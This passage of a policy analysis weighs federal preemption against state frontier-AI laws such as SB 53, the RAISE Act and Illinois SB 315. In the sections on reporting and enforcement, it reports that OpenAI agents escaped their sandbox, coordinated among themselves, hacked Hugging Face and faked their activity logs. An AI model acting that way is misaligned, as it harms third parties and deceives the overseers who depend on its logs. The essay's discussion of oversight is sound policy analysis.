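Trahan moved the FRONTIER Act in the opposite direction on 19 November 2026, when she released a summary of her updated bill and promised that the full text would follow, according to her announcement as reproduced by Targeted News Service. Broadband Breakfast reports that the summary replaces section 9's ban with what she calls "floor preemption". Under this approach, state laws more protective than the federal act would survive.

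On the same day, three other members, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, outlined a second proposal for a federal minimum standard, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reporting and greater transparency from frontier developers, and provide civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

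Neither proposal had published bill text by early December, and their effect could depend heavily on how "more protective" is defined. If a court compared the laws duty by duty, and the federal duties matched those in the July bill, SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline would be less protective than the federal 72-hour deadline, but its whistleblower section would be more protective because the July bill has none.

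By the same comparison, the Illinois audit would have a good chance of surviving. Its auditor checks a company's transparency reports and internal-use summaries as well as its framework, while the federal compliance auditor would check only the framework. The chatbot law would still apply, since neither proposal appears to displace state rules on chatbots.

A federal floor would preserve state protections but could increase duplication for companies. They would have to report incidents to the federal government as well as to the states, and very large developers might have to deal with the Illinois audit, a federal compliance audit and a verification organization.

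The states' federal-equivalence clauses could remove much of this extra work. The July bill sets the same reporting deadline as New York and Illinois and counts more events as incidents than they do. The audits it requires might also help it meet Illinois's stricter conditions. Congress could make designation easier by matching the federal duties to the conditions in the state clauses.

### Which federal standards would become binding

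The bills would also change who sets testing standards, as the table shows for the proposals with the most detail.

| Proposal | Who would be in charge | What developers would have to do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Energy Department | Submit the most powerful models for federal testing | Program due within 90 days of enactment |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Commerce Department and CAISI, which would become a regulator outside NIST | Publish frameworks, report incidents and undergo licensed audits | Large developers would need a licensed auditor within a year |
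| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Meet minimum framework requirements and undergo audits | Rules due within 180 days; most duties begin after a year or more |

Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* would change federal testing most directly, by making it compulsory. The penalty for noncompliance would be at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill's stated purpose, in the text on AGORA, is to give Congress evidence for future regulation.

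The Great American AI Act draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year and authority over the auditing system, according to Bullock. It would also have let the Commerce Department set minimum quality standards for what companies publish. A separate model-testing program would have been voluntary, so a company could have declined some federal tests.

The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI, NIST or the NSA. Its new under secretary would write binding minimum requirements for frameworks and could draw on NIST's guidance. Organizations seeking an auditing license would submit a plan with their own benchmarks and methods, and the under secretary would approve it only if every part was adequate. Private auditors would therefore design many of the tests. CAISI's and the NSA's tests would remain voluntary unless the new rules or an auditor's approved plan required them.

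A bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would give the Department of Homeland Security a central role in reporting. According to her office's summary, the bill would require large frontier developers to write risk protocols and publish transparency reports. It would also preempt state laws "related to" regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. That wording would easily cover SB 53's framework duty and the Illinois audit, but probably not the chatbot law.

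### Prospects after the midterm elections

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 other AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

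Democrats will control the House in the next Congress, which makes a broad ceiling less likely. Trahan's change suggests that even Democrats who accepted preemption in June now want stronger state laws to survive. But a bill still has to pass the Senate and would normally need the president's signature, and the White House has asked for a minimally burdensome standard. It is also unclear whether Obernolte, who spent months seeking a Democratic partner for preemption, would support a floor.

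Industry groups may decide that a federal floor gives them too little. Trahan's office quoted nine organizations praising the July bill, and the trade group CCIA was not among them, even though that version protected developers from state rules considerably more than her November revision does.

Congress could still attach a short preemption clause to a larger bill in December, as House leaders considered doing in 2025. Otherwise, the RAISE Act and the first duties under SB 315 will take effect on 1 January, two days before the current Congress ends.

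## Whether two layers of rules bring confusion or more safety

Much of the debate in Congress depends on what happens when a state and the federal government both oversee the same AI developer. Opponents of the state laws expect wasted work and slower progress, while supporters expect officials to miss fewer dangers. These are mostly predictions, because SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect.

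### The argument that duplication does harm

People who want a single national standard reason roughly as follows:

1. State rules differ enough to create real extra work.
2. The work slows developers down or takes skilled people away from safety.
3. One federal standard would protect the public just as well.

If all three claims hold, the state laws cost something and add nothing.

The state rules differ, but the differences affect very few companies. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counted twelve developers worldwide that had published a policy on catastrophic risk after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Some of them may be below a state threshold, and a few other companies may be above it, so the main duties probably apply to about a dozen firms.

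Those firms can reuse most of their paperwork, because the three laws share most of their text. A supporter of preemption could answer that three attorneys general might still interpret the same words differently. They might disagree, for example, about whether a change to a framework is "material", and a cautious developer would then have to follow the strictest interpretation. That has not happened yet, since only California's law is in force.

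Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what the three frontier laws cost. The trade group CCIA's forecast of $600 billion in federal savings covers every kind of state AI law and was made before any of the frontier laws took effect.

Suppose, for illustration, that a large developer needs 20 people to comply with the three laws, at $500,000 a year each including overheads. The $10 million annual cost would be 2% of revenue for a company that only just counts as large and 0.1% for one that earns $10 billion. A national law with the same duties would save only the cost of duplicated work, because the developer would still have to write a framework and assess its models. If a quarter of the work is duplicated, the law would save $2.5 million a year.

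The claim that duplicated rules take experts away from testing models is harder to dismiss, because few people can judge whether a model would help somebody make a pathogen, and a company cannot quickly hire more of them. But most of the duplicated work is filing, which doesn't require these experts. They assess a model once, however many states receive the summary. Illinois's audit may take more of their time from 2028, because an auditor will probably want to question the people who ran the tests.

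No published study seems to have measured either a slowdown or a loss of safety staff. CSIS found that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most ambitious ones failed. Developers would therefore probably do much of the required work anyway. Bullock wrote in November 2025, before SB 53 took effect, that the state AI laws then in force placed no significant burden on developers. He was more concerned that lawmakers may find it hard to change early rules for a new technology, even after those rules turn out to suit it badly.

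Developers' requests are better evidence than general warnings about a patchwork of state laws, although companies have mixed motives. In 2025, OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued that separate state rules cause friction and duplication. In 2026, the company endorsed SB 315 despite its audit requirement. By August, after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was asking California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

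A company that thought state law was badly slowing it down would be unlikely to ask a state for more rules, even though a company in trouble has good reasons to sound cooperative and a rich developer may not mind rules that a smaller rival would struggle to meet.

Anthropic has supported state laws and tried to replace parts of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had played a key role in SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted that statement in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* but also criticized a draft federal bill, shared by Anthropic with Congress, that would have preempted significant parts of state law. The two positions are compatible because Anthropic said when it endorsed SB 53 that it would prefer federal rules but did not want to wait for Washington.

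Nobody can yet test the claim that a federal standard would protect the public as well as the state laws do, because no binding federal standard exists. A federal law could be better than the state laws. For example, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would require a report of stolen model weights even if nobody had been hurt. But a federal law could also be weaker, or federal officials could neglect it. If Congress removed the state laws without replacing them, the public would have to rely mainly on voluntary tests and the companies' promises in the White House Accord.

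### Whether states can run technical audits

A better reason than duplication to want federal rules is Bullock's argument that states lack the staff and legal powers to run a technically demanding program, while the federal government has far more of both. His main example is Illinois, where SB 315 gives state officials no explicit power to write audit rules, so the audits depend on phrases in the act such as "generally accepted auditing standards" and "demonstrated competence".

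The developer also pays its own auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble, until only the fear of a later lawsuit discourages a company from hiring one that approves everything. SB 315 forbids fees that depend on the result, but an auditor that wants to be rehired the next year still has an incentive to be lenient.

A federal agency could license auditors, revoke their licenses and write rules on their conflicts of interest. New York's new office has some rulemaking power too, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could oversee California software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department.

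Bullock concedes that the department might not use such powers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. The department also missed its March deadline for listing burdensome state laws, a much easier job than licensing auditors. Bullock would still create the powers now, so that officials could use them if a serious incident changed their minds.

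States have meanwhile been adding capacity to enforce AI rules. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was building an AI accountability program in February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), and New York has since created an enforcement unit.

These offices can investigate whether a company told the truth, as attorneys general do in other industries. Judging whether a test for dangerous capabilities was sound takes specialized engineers, and a state probably has few. Bullock's argument is therefore strong against technical audits run by states, but much weaker against state duties to publish a framework, report an incident and avoid misleading the public.

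### The argument that a second layer adds safety

Supporters of the state laws make four claims:

1. Federal testing is largely voluntary, so a developer can decline it.
2. State law turns a developer's published commitments into promises that officials can enforce.
3. Two sets of officials miss fewer problems than one.
4. States can try different rules and learn from the results.

The claim about federal testing is true, and a developer's promise to cooperate may not last. An early version of OpenAI's safety framework committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access". Zhu found that the next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluations. OpenAI published a list of twelve changes with the new version but did not include this one.

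### Whether developers keep their published promises

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The group said that the model had reached that risk level but that OpenAI did not appear to have added the safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous".

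California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests one reason penalties may be rare. Each company writes the promises it is held to, and officials will find it hard to prove that a company broke a vague one.

A developer can also promise very little. Bullock, for example, thought xAI complied with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" framework that described its practices in cursory and general terms. He saw no realistic way for California to demand as much detail as xAI's competitors usually provide.

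xAI revised that framework in June 2026, at about the time Bullock was writing, so his criticism may not apply to the current version. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of the leading AI companies, named xAI among five developers that had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It still concluded that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

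Zhu counted 44 material changes to xAI's commitments in its June revision. Of these, 24 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 10 strengthened one and 10 added one. Zhu found no public account of the revision from xAI. SB 53 requires a published justification for any material modification. The law does not define "material", but 44 changes would seem to qualify. California does not appear to have acted on this either.

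Zhu's study comes closest to measuring how developers behave under SB 53. It tracks 710 commitments across successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Where a company had published an account of a revision, Zhu checked whether someone reading only that account would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction.

A reader of the companies' own accounts would not learn of 64% of the material changes. On a more lenient test, which accepts a vague mention of the subject, 30% were missing. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies left 70% of weakened commitments out of their accounts, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

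California's requirement that companies justify changes has not visibly helped. Companies failed to clearly announce 60% of changes in the three revisions completed before 2026 and 67% in the five completed afterward. Eight revisions are far too few to show that the law had no effect. Zhu also relied on language models for much of the coding, and no one else coded the changes independently.

But the result fits the wording of the law, because a company can explain why it revised its framework without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. New York's office might be able to require such a list under its rulemaking power.

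Enforcement may also affect what companies are willing to promise. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, criticized the framework as a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz.

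Zhu adds that Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into a compliance document and did not make this clear when it described the revision. Anthropic also withdrew three earlier versions of the Frontier Compliance Framework, so outsiders cannot check its list of changes against them. If a state can fine a company for breaking its promises, the company's lawyers will presumably advise it to make fewer. The state laws set no minimum standard for what a framework must promise, and adding one would reduce that problem.

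None of this evidence shows whether the frameworks have improved since SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed them in detail in December 2025, a month before the law took effect. Researchers could repeat the assessment now and compare the results, but they would struggle to attribute any improvement to the California law, because many of the same companies were also preparing for European rules.

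### Whether two enforcers miss less

A second enforcer helps only if it does not make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each of two agencies misses 40% of violations. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 16%. If both read the same company-written summary, the second may miss nearly everything the first did.

The three states share one definition of a critical safety incident, so none of them requires developers to report events that fall outside it. This similarity keeps compliance costs low, but it also means that each additional state adds less protection.

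The Hugging Face hack is the best example so far. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a message board where they could communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that nobody had died or been injured, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

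Snow's conclusion may have been premature. Later that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own investigation of the incident. METR said the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This is some evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI itself, as the law's deception category requires, but California would still have to prove the category's other conditions.

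The public first learned of the break-in on 16 July from the victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its role days later. State officials then used powers much older than the frontier laws. Iowa and Alabama have no frontier-AI law, but on 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI about the hack, and on 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena.

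California Attorney General Bonta went further, opening a formal investigation into the hack and serving OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also calls the company a public nuisance.

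A state can bring claims about deception and public nuisance without showing that a critical safety incident occurred. Bonta's allegations remain unproven, but the lawsuit is the most forceful state action yet over a frontier model's behavior. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball noted reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate its own probe of OpenAI and other developers.

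The episode supports having two sets of officials, but it is weaker evidence for the frontier laws. California's reporting rule did not produce a report, and several states started inquiries without any such rule. But they could do so only because the hack had become public. They might never have learned of an incident that stayed inside a company's own network.

Officials can also use subpoenas to compel answers that invited researchers cannot, including about how well a company's safeguards worked and how effectively it responded to an incident. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the researchers agreed not to investigate the effectiveness of the company's safeguards or its response.

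California's first summary of incident reports is due from 1 January 2027, and it may contain little. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the summary is empty, readers will not know whether no qualifying incidents occurred that year or companies failed to report them.

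### What outside reviewers could check at Anthropic

Even a well-staffed agency depends on evidence that it can check. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

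The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In November METR published two more assessments, this time with much greater access. Both were about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

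METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. Readers therefore cannot check most of the reasoning and have to trust METR's judgment, and METR had to rely on Anthropic for access. The redactions may still have been reasonable, since publishing research methods could speed up a race that worries safety groups.

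SB 53 would not have settled whether the models had crossed the threshold, because it requires no audit. Illinois's law could do more from 2028, when auditors with access to unredacted documents will have to examine whether a model has reached any threshold at which the company's framework requires action.

Even reviewers with full access may not reach a clear answer. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. An auditor from an ordinary accounting firm is unlikely to reach a firmer conclusion.

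### Whether states learn from different rules

Nobody can easily predict which rules a new technology will need. Bullock gives the example of electricity, which cities regulated at first. States began to take over in 1907, and Congress gave a federal agency power over interstate wholesale sales in 1935. He argues that a lawmaker five or ten years after electricity's arrival could not have divided those responsibilities sensibly. On this view, states should try several approaches to AI, and Congress should later preempt narrow categories of state law that it understands well.

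Three laws with largely shared text don't test very different approaches. California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much bolder. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described its successor, SB 53, as much narrower and "very light-touch".

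Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face hack. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Both may be right, but these are guesses because the bill never took effect.

The enacted laws differ mainly in Illinois's audit requirement, New York's rulemaking power and the deadlines for incident reports. Congress could learn from comparing them, especially about whether audits find problems that published documents miss. But incident reports are confidential, and some of the state summaries will not arrive until 2029. States that want others to learn from their laws will need to publish more than the laws now require.

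### California's vehicle-emission standards

California's power to set its own emissions standards for new cars, which requires a federal waiver, is the best-known case of a state working alongside a federal regulator. Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's standards, but only if they copy them exactly. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of rules, however many states adopt California's.

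The arrangement has led to stricter national rules. California adopted a low-emission vehicle program in 1990, and several northeastern states moved to copy it. Carmakers preferred to build one kind of car for the whole country, so in 1998 they agreed to sell cleaner cars nationwide, starting in the Northeast with the 1999 models, before the Environmental Protection Agency had the power to impose tighter standards. The agency says that new passenger vehicles are now about 99% cleaner for common pollutants than 1970 models. Some of that improvement is due to California, but nobody can separate its share exactly from the effects of federal rules and better technology.

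California also made mistakes and corrected them. Its 1990 program required zero-emission vehicles to make up 2% of large carmakers' sales in the state by 1998. Regulators dropped that early target in 1996 because batteries were not ready. A national mandate would have imposed the same mistake on every state.

The waiver has also caused confusion. The first Trump administration withdrew part of California's authority in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions that canceled three waivers, including one for California's plan to phase out new gasoline cars by 2035, and California sued. Carmakers plan models years ahead, so these reversals can cost them more than two stable standards would.

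The comparison with AI fails in two ways. A laboratory can measure the nitrogen oxides in a car's exhaust and produce a number that both governments accept, but no comparable test measures the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe. The car rules also force companies to change their products, while the frontier laws mostly require documents and reports, so complying with two layers of AI rules should cost much less.

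But Congress deliberately limited carmakers to two standards, and nothing comparable limits the number of state AI laws. If twenty states wrote different frontier laws, the car precedent would be a reason for Congress to step in.

### Data-breach notification

State data-breach laws are closer to the frontier laws because they require companies to disclose a problem. California's, the first, took effect in 2003. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their personal records. Attorneys general in other states demanded the same for their residents, and the company then notified about 110,000 more people across the country.

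California's law made the ChoicePoint breach public, and in 2006 the Federal Trade Commission used existing federal law to obtain $15 million in penalties and compensation from the company. Other states soon passed notification laws, and by 2018 all fifty had one. Members of Congress have proposed a general national standard many times, but Congress has never passed one.

Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that state data-breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average. They compared reports of identity theft from 2002 to 2009, using the fact that states adopted the laws at different times. The effect is modest, but nobody yet has a similar estimate of harm avoided for the frontier-AI laws.

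The patchwork of breach laws also burdens companies. States define personal information differently, and some set deadlines such as 30 days while others use phrases such as "without unreasonable delay". A company that loses the records of customers in all fifty states may need lawyers to check every statute. Large companies have learned to manage this, often by following the strictest rules, but a small business may not know which laws apply when it has its first breach. The frontier-AI laws spare most small companies their heaviest duties, so the comparison with breach laws probably overstates the burden of state AI laws.

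The comparison with breach laws may also exaggerate the benefit of the frontier laws. A person who receives a breach notice can freeze their credit or change a password, and a company may improve its security to avoid the embarrassment of sending one. Reports under the frontier laws go confidentially to state officials, so the public cannot react and the company faces less embarrassment. Researchers can also compare thousands of breaches, but a statistical study is unlikely to detect the effect of the frontier laws if they prevent one catastrophe in twenty years.

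The most useful difference is when a company has to report. Breach laws generally require notice when somebody obtains personal data without permission, although many states make an exception if harm is unlikely. Victims can then act before a thief empties their accounts. The frontier laws don't require a company to report stolen model weights until somebody has been hurt, and by then officials have lost their best chance to prevent the harm.
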